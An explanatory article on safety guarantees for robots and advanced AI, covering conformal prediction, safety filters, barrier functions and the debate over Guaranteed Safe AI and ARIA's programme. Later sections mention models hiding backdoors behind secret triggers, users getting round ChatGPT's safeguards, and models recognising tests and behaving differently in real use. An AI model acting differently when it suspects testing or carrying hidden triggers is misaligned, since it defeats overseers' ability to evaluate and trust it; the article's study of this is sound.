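The next policy depends on the new margin, so both sides of the equation contain unknowns. The equation is simple to solve if changing the margin by one metre can change people's paths by at most κ metres, with κ below 1. Suppose the current margin is 2 metres, the new data give q = 0.8, and κ = 0.5. The new margin r must be at least 0.8 + 0.5 × (2 − r), and the smallest solution is 1.2 metres. A margin of 0.8 metres would not account for how people react to the car's new behaviour.

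In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the robust method kept coverage at its 90% target while the margin shrank and the car's route improved. Recalibrating without the added term made coverage fall almost to zero in the early rounds. Calibrating only once also led to coverage near zero, because the predictor didn't account for the pedestrian moving out of the car's way.

A second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, was less revealing. The robust method reduced the margin from 8 metres to about 1, but no method caused any collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. The experiment also used a κ of 0.6, although the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below one third. The safety theorem doesn't have that requirement.

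The hardest assumption to justify is the limit on people's reactions. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross or wait may take a completely different path after a tiny change in the car's speed, and then no modest value of β is valid. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data, but the guarantee would then depend on the estimate. The confidence level also applies to each round separately, so at 95% per round, the risks of an invalid margin could add up to 100% over 20 rounds.

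### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), starts from a policy that is already acceptably safe and asks how far a new one may depart from it. The safe policy π₀ has left a record of actions and whether each broke a safety rule. The new policy π promises more reward, but nobody has tested it. The method limits how much more likely any action can become:

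$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\bigl(\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\bigr).$$

Here x is the situation, a is the action, and β now limits the departure from the safe policy. If the safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and the new one would take it 50% of the time, β = 5 caps the action's probability at 5%, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

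To choose β, the method estimates how often the combined policy would break the rule. It does this from the safe policy's record, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. The estimate also includes one imaginary case with the worst possible outcome, to allow for the action not yet taken. Starting from the safe end, the method raises β and stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerated risk α. Testing every value and picking the highest one that looked safe would favour values whose risk the data happened to understate, much like certifying the best of 200 policies on the results used to choose it.

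If breaking the rule counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as a loss of 0, the theorem limits the expected loss to α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single observation. With α = 5% and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. But the exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of biological molecule design. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. A moderate limit reduced that share and slightly improved the best design found, because the model wasted fewer attempts. None of the experiments involved navigation.

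Applying the method to a driving policy would be harder. The safe policy must sometimes take the actions that the new policy takes more often, or its record contains no evidence about them. Differences in how likely each policy is to take an action also compound over a run. If each action in a 100-step run is 10% more likely under the new policy, the whole run is nearly 14,000 times more likely, so a few recorded runs could dominate the estimate. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the distribution of situations stays the same, but a car that drives differently meets different situations.

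### Time to stop and somewhere to stop

A correct warning can't prevent a crash if it comes too late. The drone in Farid and colleagues' experiments takes about half a second to stop and receives 20 images a second, so its predictor has to recognise a crash about ten images ahead. They count a warning as correct if it comes at any step before the crash. To measure how many crashes the warnings can prevent, an error rate has to count late warnings as misses.

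The robot also needs something safe to do. Lindemann and colleagues' safety proof holds only if the planner finds a route at every step, and wide margins can block every route. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) shows that an earlier planner found no route when a pedestrian's predicted position made the destination look unsafe. The paper's own planner is designed so that a safe plan at the start guarantees one at every later step. A robot that asks for help needs a person nearby and must be able to wait for the answer, which is easier for a robot arm at a table than for a car in traffic.

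False alarms matter more as crashes become rarer. Suppose a car would crash once in a million trips, and its alarm catches 95% of crashes but also stops the car on 5% of safe trips. The car would stop unnecessarily about 50,000 times for every crash the alarm might prevent. If each stop on a fast road has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, those stops would cause about five serious injuries, and the car would be safer without the alarm.

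## Worst-case guarantees from a model

A safety filter checks each action a policy chooses before the robot takes it, because an alarm can correctly predict a crash but come too late to prevent it. The filter calculates whether the robot could still avoid a crash after the action. If so, it allows the action, and otherwise it substitutes a safer one. If the filter's model of the robot and its surroundings is correct, engineers can prove that the robot never crashes, whichever policy it runs.

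### The last moment to brake

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate of at most a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so continuing is safe while the distance d to the wall satisfies

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If it is half a metre from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision.

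Reachability analysis extends this reasoning to more complicated machines. The state x is everything the model needs to predict the robot's motion, which here means distance and speed. The failure set contains the states the robot must avoid, such as touching the wall. The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. For the braking robot, the boundary of the safe set is the curve d = v²/(2a).

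### The safety value function

Let h(x) be the robot's current margin, here its distance from the wall. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin in the rest of the run if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\, h(x_t).$$

The braking robot stays farthest from the wall by braking fully, and its closest approach is then V = d − v²/(2a). Three metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, V is 2 metres. Half a metre from the wall at the same speed, V is −0.5 metres, because the robot needs another half a metre to stop. The safe set contains the states where V is positive.

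Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, give the Bellman equation for V, where f(x, u) is the state that follows action u:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

The robot's closest approach happens either now or later, and how close it comes later depends on its next action. A computer can solve the equation by starting with V equal to h everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. If wind can push the robot, the calculation uses the worst gust the model allows after each action.

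The least-restrictive filter then follows a simple rule for a policy π:

$$u = \begin{cases}\pi(x) & \text{if } V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) > 0,\\[2pt] \arg\max_{u'} V\big(f(x,u')\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a safety filter that intervenes only when no safe trajectory would remain after the policy's action.

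Suppose V is positive at the current state. By the Bellman equation, at least one action leads to a state where V is no lower, so the filter has a safe replacement. Any action the filter lets through also leads to a state with positive V. V therefore stays positive throughout the run, and since h is never smaller than V, the robot never reaches the failure set. This proof holds however the policy chooses its actions.

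### A late command and a slippery floor

The braking rule assumes that the robot brakes the instant it reaches the boundary. If the brake command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 0.2 metres of its last metre before it starts to brake, and hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

The rule also assumes that the value of a is correct. If dust on the floor reduces braking from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the robot. The robot now needs 1.33 metres to stop but still starts braking at 1 metre, so it hits the wall at 1 metre per second, half its original speed.

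An engineer can repair the proof by allowing for a delay τ, a distance error of up to e, and the weakest plausible braking:

$$d_{\text{measured}} > e + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}}.$$

With a 10-centimetre sensor error, the robot must now start braking 1.63 metres from the wall. If the policy might also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during the delay, the distance rises to 1.92 metres. Each allowance makes the robot brake farther from the wall, and the proof holds only while the real delay, error and braking stay within the allowances.

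A safety filter with an exact model can still fail if it can change the controls only at intervals. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulated a robot that drives at a fixed 0.3 metres per second and can steer but not brake. The robot had to cross an enclosure with four round obstacles, using a controller that deliberately ignored them. The filter had the exact equations of motion and the robot's exact position, but it could change the steering only every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. With the standard boundary, between 5 and 11 of 100 runs avoided collisions, depending on the interval.

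Borquez then enlarged the unsafe region to include every state from which the robot could enter it within one interval, assuming the worst possible steering. The number of safe runs rose substantially, to between 67 and 86, but the paper also contains a proof that the enlarged boundary makes the robot safe. The proof assumes that the safe controller can always keep the robot out of the original unsafe region. That region was calculated assuming continuous steering, but the safe controller also has to wait for the next update.

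In the remaining collisions, the robot typically went 6 to 16 millimetres too far. This is less than the 2-centimetre spacing of the grid on which Borquez calculated V, so rounding may explain some of the collisions. The failures show how easily a small mismatch invalidates a proof when the filter intervenes only at the last moment.

### Barrier functions

A least-restrictive filter does nothing until the robot reaches the boundary and then takes over completely, which can make the robot's movements jerky. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a smoother version that picks the safe action closest to the policy's output.

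A control barrier function makes the filter act earlier. It is a function B(x) that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its boundary, and the filter allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dB}{dt} \ge -\alpha B.$$

The robot may approach the boundary, but more slowly as it gets closer. For the braking robot, with B = d − v²/(2a), the condition requires a braking rate of at least a(1 − αB/v). With α = 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second may coast when it is 3 metres from the wall. At the same speed, it must brake at half force at 2 metres and at full force at 1 metre.

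If every state in the region has an available action that meets the condition, a robot that starts inside and always takes such an action never leaves. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, calls this forward invariance. An engineer can choose a region smaller than the largest safe set to make it easier to describe, but the robot then has to avoid some safe states.

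The same reasoning applies to a robot arm working beside a person. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer by Thumm and Althoff that lets the arm carry out an action only if it could still stop completely before the person could come within its range. The layer accounts for everywhere the person could go, whereas the conformal methods predict where a pedestrian will probably go. A sudden movement therefore doesn't break the guarantee unless the person moves faster than the model allows. However, the arm will stop more often, including for people who didn't intend to reach towards it.

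### From grids to neural networks

Calculating V exactly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Borquez's robot has only three, two for position and one for heading, and the grid already had 5.1 million points. With 100 points for each variable, a state with six variables needs a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives six continuous variables as the limit for this method, fewer than the twelve in a standard model of a four-rotor drone.

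A neural network can approximate V in many more dimensions, but we then have to prove that the network satisfies the safety condition at every state. Testing a million states isn't enough, because the network could be wrong between them. Formal verification programs calculate with whole ranges of inputs instead. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Its output must lie between 1 and 4, so one calculation covers every x and y in those ranges. Over many layers these ranges become too wide to prove anything, so the program divides the inputs into smaller regions and checks each one. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

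Researchers therefore often use learned filters without verifying them. Wan and colleagues give the example of a barrier function that So and colleagues built from a policy's value function. The theorem covers the exact function, but the experiments used a neural network approximation without checking that it met the theorem's condition. Tan and colleagues provide a way to check such approximations. Recent experiments use learned filters on problems with many more dimensions than a grid can handle. Tabbara and colleagues used a 10-dimensional state in 2025, and Oh and colleagues used a benchmark with more than 40 observation dimensions, but neither gave a proof for the learned value function.

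### A small model of each room

Another way to avoid verifying a large network is to learn a small model of what it does and verify the model instead. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) apply this to an agent that must cross a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. They train one policy for each exit direction, together with a simplified model of the room. A planner then uses the simplified models to calculate which exit to take from each room.

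The guarantee limits how far the simplified model's predictions can be from the truth. Let L measure the model's errors in predicting the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ξ be the share of steps at which a run restarts. For a single policy, the predicted and true values differ by at most

$$\frac{L}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

The value here is the probability of success, discounted by γ so that slower successes count for less. It can't exceed 1, so a useful bound must be well below 1. In the experiments, γ was 0.99, which multiplies L by 100, and the estimates of L ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Even with ξ at its maximum of 1, the bound is at least 48, which is vacuous. The bound for the whole building includes further factors and is no better.

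The predictions were poor. With nine rooms and an agent that could survive two hits, the model predicted a discounted value of 0.43, but the measured value was 0.01. The agent reached its goal in 70% of those runs, while a single network trained on the whole grid never learned to reach it. With 49 rooms, success fell to 2.7%, even though the agent had more lives. Combining policies made a hard task possible, but the theorem gives no useful assurance about how well the combined policies will perform.

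### Filters that learn from camera images

The proofs so far assume that the filter has access to the robot's state. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, and nobody has an equation for how those pixels will change when the robot turns. Reinforcement learning can still estimate V from experience, by training a critic to predict how close the robot will come to an obstacle and a backup policy to maximize that distance.

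The resulting filter is no longer proved safe. If the critic is too optimistic, the filter intervenes too late, and if the backup policy is poor, the robot may crash from a state where a better policy would have escaped. Some mistakes are also unavoidable with images alone. If a closed glass door and an open doorway look the same to the camera, the filter must either stop the robot at both or let it drive on at both.

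The usual training method adds another error. As *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) points out, a value function learned with a discount doesn't meet the definition of a safety filter. The discounted equation mixes the current margin into the value:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{h(x),\; \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

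Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle and will certainly be 0.1 metres inside it at the next step. The true value is −0.1, but with γ = 0.8 the discounted value is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.02, so the filter would classify the state as safe even though a collision is certain. Developers can reduce this error by raising γ towards 1 during training, but other approximation errors remain.

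A learned filter therefore needs a statistical certificate. To produce one, Tabbara and colleagues record 10,000 states, run the learned backup policy from each, and compare the safety margin it achieves with the one the value function predicted. They then use conformal prediction to turn the overestimates into a correction. The filter takes over when the predicted safety margin minus this correction is zero or less.

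This stage alone doesn't certify the robot, because a new margin changes when the filter intervenes and therefore which states the robot visits. In the second stage, Tabbara and colleagues keep the policy and filter fixed, run them from N new starting states, and count the k runs that fail. They describe the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, whose lower 5% point is exactly the 95% limit from the binomial formula for test runs. The certificate is therefore an ordinary test of the finished system, although the paper derives it from conformal prediction. It needs starting states from the distribution the robot will meet in use.

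They also tried an ensemble of five learned filters. The policy keeps control as long as at least one filter classifies the next state as safe. If none does, the filter with the highest estimate takes over. They tested each method in 50 trials on a simulated highway, where a car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming towards it.

| Method | Trials with a collision or a car off the road |
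|---|---|
| Policy alone | 46% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
| Average single filter | 8% |
| Best single filter | 2% |
| Ensemble of five | 4% |

The ensemble's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which filter is bad. However, with two failures in just 50 trials, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 12%.

Making the filters more cautious didn't always make the car safer. The worst of the five filters had the largest safety margin. A very cautious filter takes over when the car is still far from danger, and the backup policy had rarely trained in such situations. This couldn't happen with an exact value function, because a replacement action that is safe in the model is safe however early the filter uses it.

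### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, which Hsu and colleagues first released in 2022, combines a learned camera-based filter with a PAC-Bayes bound. The filter is meant to prevent collisions, and the bound accounts for how often the filter and the policy fail in new rooms.

In the first stage, "Sim", the robot trains in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture. The main policy learns to reach a target and a backup policy learns to stay away from obstacles, both from colour images. Before each action, the critic predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If the predicted distance is less than 10 centimetres, the backup policy takes over. The main policy also receives random numbers at the start of each run, and training rewards it for taking recognisably different routes when those numbers differ.

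The second stage, "Lab", uses 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts. Hsu and colleagues say this stage could use a test track or warehouse, but they simulated it too. Training in this stage keeps the networks fixed and changes only the distribution of the random numbers, much as Ren and colleagues did with styles of gripping mugs. The resulting bound holds with 99% confidence.

In the last stage, "Real", a four-legged robot walked through ten furnished spaces in a Princeton University building, with three runs in each. The table compares it with a robot trained the same way but without a filter, and with SQRL, an earlier method whose filter learns only from whether crashes happen and has no guarantee. A run is safe if the robot never collides, and successful if it also reaches the target.

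| | With filter | Without filter | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed success | 70.1% | 29.7% | none |
| Measured success, new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Success, real rooms | 76.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Guaranteed safety | 70.8% | 30.4% | none |
| Measured safety, new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Safety, real rooms | 86.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

(The paper's text gives 36.6% and 78.6% as the guarantees for success, but its table lists them as measured rates.)

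The filter more than doubled both the guaranteed and the measured success rate, but the robot without a filter was an unusually weak baseline. Hsu and colleagues report that it did worse in these rooms than an ordinary single policy, probably because it crashed so often while exploring many different routes that it learned little. In simpler rooms, where the unfiltered robot trained well, the filter raised the guaranteed success rate from 73.5% to 87.6% and the measured rate from 88.6% to 94.5%. SQRL's results also suggest that much of the improvement comes from having any filter, though only the PAC-Bayes training provides a guarantee.

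In the 30 real runs, the filtered robot succeeded 23 times, collided four times and failed to finish three times. All three unfinished runs were in the same room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle. With a 5-centimetre threshold, the robot reached the target in that room. But that threshold had a lower overall success rate in simulation, at 67.8%, than 10 centimetres (78.6%) or 15 centimetres (76.2%).

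Hsu and colleagues say the real runs validate the guarantee. The results are consistent with it, but 23 successes in 30 runs would be compatible with a true success rate of 61% even if the runs were independent, and these runs took place in only ten rooms. The theorem also covers new rooms from the simulated Lab distribution, not a university building. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no shift between Lab and Real, and argue that a certificate is still useful if the shift is slight.

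The paper describes its safety as worst-case because a single collision at any moment makes the whole run unsafe. This is stricter than averaging over the steps of a run, but the guarantee would still allow almost three runs in ten to end in a collision.

### The price of a credible check

Using camera images instead of a known state made the filter usable in furnished rooms, but left it with a 70% guarantee instead of a proof. Wan and colleagues see a similar trade-off throughout their survey. They compare checks by availability (how few resources they need, and how early and often they give results) and credibility (how well a good score predicts the robot's actual performance).

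People who watch a robot can judge directly whether it did what they wanted, but this takes a lot of their time. Scores from a neural network that evaluates videos are easier to obtain, but they can be wrong in situations unlike the network's training data. Signals that the policy already produces, such as its own uncertainty, are the easiest to obtain. They measure how familiar a situation is to the policy, so a failure that looks familiar can get a good score. Across the survey, the more credible checks are generally harder to obtain.

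Formal checks fit this pattern less well. A computer can evaluate the braking inequality in far less than a millisecond, and its answer is certain if the numbers are right. Getting the numbers right is harder, because someone has to measure the brakes on every kind of floor and supply a distance sensor that never errs by more than the stated amount. Wan and colleagues write that formal checks take little computation to repeat once the state information is available, and are credible only where the model fits the task. They observed the trade-off across very different methods but did not prove it, and better sensors could improve both sides of it.

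Their survey also gives a reason to prefer a filter with a proof when a policy trains with the filter in place. A low average error rate may be enough for ranking finished policies. But training rewards shortcuts, so a policy will tend to find one that passes through a state where a learned filter is too optimistic. A filter with a proof has no such states, as long as the robot and its surroundings match the model.

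### A small filter around a large policy

The usual reply to the trade-off is that only the filter needs a proof. A policy with billions of parameters may be impossible to verify, but the filter's proof holds for any policy, so engineers can verify just a few lines of braking logic. They can also retrain the policy without redoing the proof, whereas a guarantee from test runs would require a new set of runs.

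Oh and colleagues prove that such a filter doesn't have to make the robot perform worse, although many researchers have assumed that it must. A perfect filter replaces every action that would leave the largest safe set and changes no other action. The robot can still do everything a failure-free policy could do, so the best policy trained with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails. An unfiltered policy could still earn more by taking risks.

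Two imperfect filters were tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. The first used a learned value function and allowed some violations during training, though fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter. The second simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop. It had no violations in any training run, and the final policies earned at least as much reward as those from the standard methods.

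The second filter works because a stationary car is safe in that simulation, but a robotaxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road is not safe. The proof covers only the failures that someone has put in the failure set, so a filter that checks only for obstacles would let a car drive into a flood.

Perception is a more basic problem, because the braking filter needs an accurate value of d. If d comes from a calibrated distance sensor, the verified part of the robot can stay small, as it did in the indoor robot whose verified filter prevented all collisions in 18 runs. If a neural network estimates d from camera images, the filter depends on another large, unverified network. When that network fails to detect a pillar, the filter correctly calculates from the wrong d that the robot has room to brake, and the robot hits the pillar.

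Engineers can try to bound the perception error as well. Wan and colleagues describe a method by Chou and colleagues that does this for a learned vision system, but the bound holds only with high probability and only near the training data. Suppose the filter is proved safe whenever the distance error stays below e and the brakes and floor match the model. Then

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{distance error ever exceeds } e) + P(\text{motion model fails}).$$

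The limit no longer depends directly on the policy, which is progress if the policy was the least reliable part. But to guarantee a crash rate below one in a million, engineers still have to show that the vision system almost never makes a serious error during a run. Showing this by testing alone takes about three million runs without a serious error. A new policy can also change this error rate, because the camera will record different scenes.

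## The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

A navigation policy has one task, and engineers can list many of the ways it might fail. AI systems that are far more general now write software, and some researchers want to use them to balance power grids and design clinical trials. Predicting how these systems will behave in untested situations is harder than it is for the drone, because nobody can draw a random sample of the tasks people will give them over the coming years. A capable system that has learned the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, could also do far more damage than a drone. When the possible loss is large enough, the acceptable failure rate is too low for test runs alone to establish.

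### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety to at least the standard required of aircraft and nuclear power plants. They propose systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI meets the specification, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

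Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid. The world model gives the possible load on each line for any weather within a stated range, and the specification forbids loads above each line's limit. If the verifier can prove that the schedule keeps loads within these limits, the grid uses it. Otherwise, a simpler backup system takes over. A safety filter around a robot's policy works the same way, but with a much smaller model.

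The guarantee can be a proof that covers every case, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with enough computation. It can also allow for several world models at once. For a set of models 𝓜 and a tolerated risk ε, a simple version is

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\; P_M(\text{the system violates the specification}) \le \varepsilon.$$

If the real world behaves like one of the models in the set, the real risk is at most ε. Adding models makes such a match more likely, but it also makes the proof harder, so the verifier will reject more of the AI's proposals.

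### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour, but tests that find none don't rule it out. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone who tampers with a model can also hide harmful behaviour behind a secret trigger, and can use cryptography to make it very hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

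Some proponents of guarantees compare advanced AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better civil engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports developing a theory of AI, but bridge engineers had much simpler systems to model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the binomial formula, this inference has only 63% confidence, and 95% would take three million miles without an intervention. They are more concerned that driving conditions may change, for example if people drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. They say developers should assume that distribution shift will occur, because powerful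 AI is likely to create new situations itself.

### When a system can recognise a test

Test results transfer less well if the system can distinguish tests from real use. A tester who flies a drone through 90 rooms assumes that it would fly the same way if nobody were testing it. That assumption is reasonable for a policy that reacts only to obstacles and its own speed. A language model, however, can detect that a scenario looks artificial and may behave differently as a result, so the tests may not show how it behaves with users.

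Suppose a system recognises a share r of its tests and never fails in those, but fails at a rate p whenever it doesn't suspect a test. Its failure rate in testing is (1 − r)p. If testing shows that this rate is at most u, the limit for real use is only

$$p \le \frac{u}{1-r}.$$

If a system passes 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate in testing, u, is 0.1% at 95% confidence. The bound on p, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, also depends on r, the share of tests it recognises. That bound is 1% if r is 90% and 10% if r is 99%. If r is 99.9% or more, the bound is at least 100% and rules nothing out. More tests would lower u, but the tester doesn't know r and so can't calculate the bound on p.

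Developers and government testers have reported that recent models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. These reports don't provide a value for r, because a model that voices suspicion may still behave the same way in real use, and a model may recognise a test without saying so. But they make it unsafe to assume that r is zero. Developers can make tests more realistic. They can also collect evidence during real use, as Waymo does, but then they learn of some failures only after the harm is done.

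Dalrymple and colleagues cite this problem as one reason to prefer a model-based approach. A verifier that checks every action during real use still works even if the AI behaved differently in tests. But this helps only if the world model is right, which the critics doubt.

### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a verifier could deduce the effects of an AI's actions. Even with such rules, someone would have to measure the current state of the relevant part of the world in enough detail to apply them. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail, but no proof that the spacecraft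 would land safely on Mars or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

Dickson also points out that today's drones don't come with proofs that they can't crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would probably be selling them if they were practical. If engineers can't guarantee that a drone will never hurt anyone, Dickson sees even less hope of a guarantee against losing control of an advanced AI. Conditional proofs exist, such as the one for the indoor robot's verified filter.

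Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many parameters for current verification tools. Using a separate world model avoids the need to verify those parameters, but someone then has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather the time spent on verification went to threat modelling, which means listing the possible dangers and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

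### How accurate the model has to be

Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that the model only has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. For example, a model can include the true claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The braking filter works this way when it assumes the weakest plausible brakes.

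In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build such approximations without making them vacuous. This is the central disagreement. An engineer can always make a model sound by allowing more outcomes, but the verifier then has to prove that all of them are acceptable. A model of a household that allowed people to do anything at any moment would be sound, but a robot limited to actions proven safe under that model could hardly move.

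Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require a detailed simulation of the human body. Ammann would instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus wouldn't infect anyone. This check would take much less computation, but a rule based on it would also block some helpful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that a full defence system built on such checks is beyond current capabilities.

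Another of Ammann's examples is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. The rough model was good enough for playing well, but Ammann notes that it had no certified limit on its error, which a guarantee would need.

Even when a model predicts well on average, errors in observations, memory or predicted motion can lead to unsafe decisions, as Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models whose error can be measured. Measuring the error is necessary, but it may be too large for the resulting bound to guarantee anything, as it was for the agent crossing a grid of rooms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*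 (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority and describes them as still challenging to construct.

Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and switches to a backup system when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them, such as whether the wind stays within a limit. Like the failure warnings for robots, the monitor needs enough time and a safe backup. Both are easier to arrange for a drone than for an AI that has just published something harmful.

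### Whether narrow guarantees are worth having

Ammann doesn't expect guarantees for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open-ended as natural language. She also considers the approach a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do. The approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann argues that the benefits of guarantees in many such areas would accumulate, and that securing critical software and infrastructure would limit the harm that a hostile person or AI could do.

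A narrow specification can also remove much of the modelling problem. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that would have to prove that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would decide which sequences are allowed and the machine would have to be provably unable to make anything else. The proof then needs no model of the human body, but people have to trust the board's list and the machine's physical security.

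Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software and wants formal methods used alongside other work on AI safety, not as a substitute for it. Machine learning will probably remain better than explicit software at many tasks, and a system that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced general AI when they argue that they are necessary.

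This complaint is fair unless the narrow guarantees cover the ways a general system could do serious harm. A secure DNA synthesiser reduces one danger no matter which AI is connected to it, but it doesn't stop an AI from manipulating people through conversation. Hatfield-Dodds also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought it was unfair to say this less than a year after the paper came out.

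### What became of Safeguarded AI

In mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme, backed by £59 million and first led by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that the most capable AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* announced a single £18 million grant for Technical Area 2, the machine-learning part of the programme.

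ARIA never awarded that grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than expected, so many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects continued.

Ammann then took over as director. The revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the new direction: AI was progressing faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Applications, now called Technical Area 2, start with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove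 the security of widely used software and hardware.

The change doesn't show that the critics were right, because neither reason for it is that world models turned out to be impossible. It does move the programme towards software, where Hatfield-Dodds also expects formal methods to be useful. A guarantee for a capable AI that controls something physical would be a more revealing test. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

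### What cheaper proofs change

ARIA's new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs, which is already happening. As an example of how much work proofs used to take, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes the core of a verified operating system called seL4. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years, or about half a day per line.

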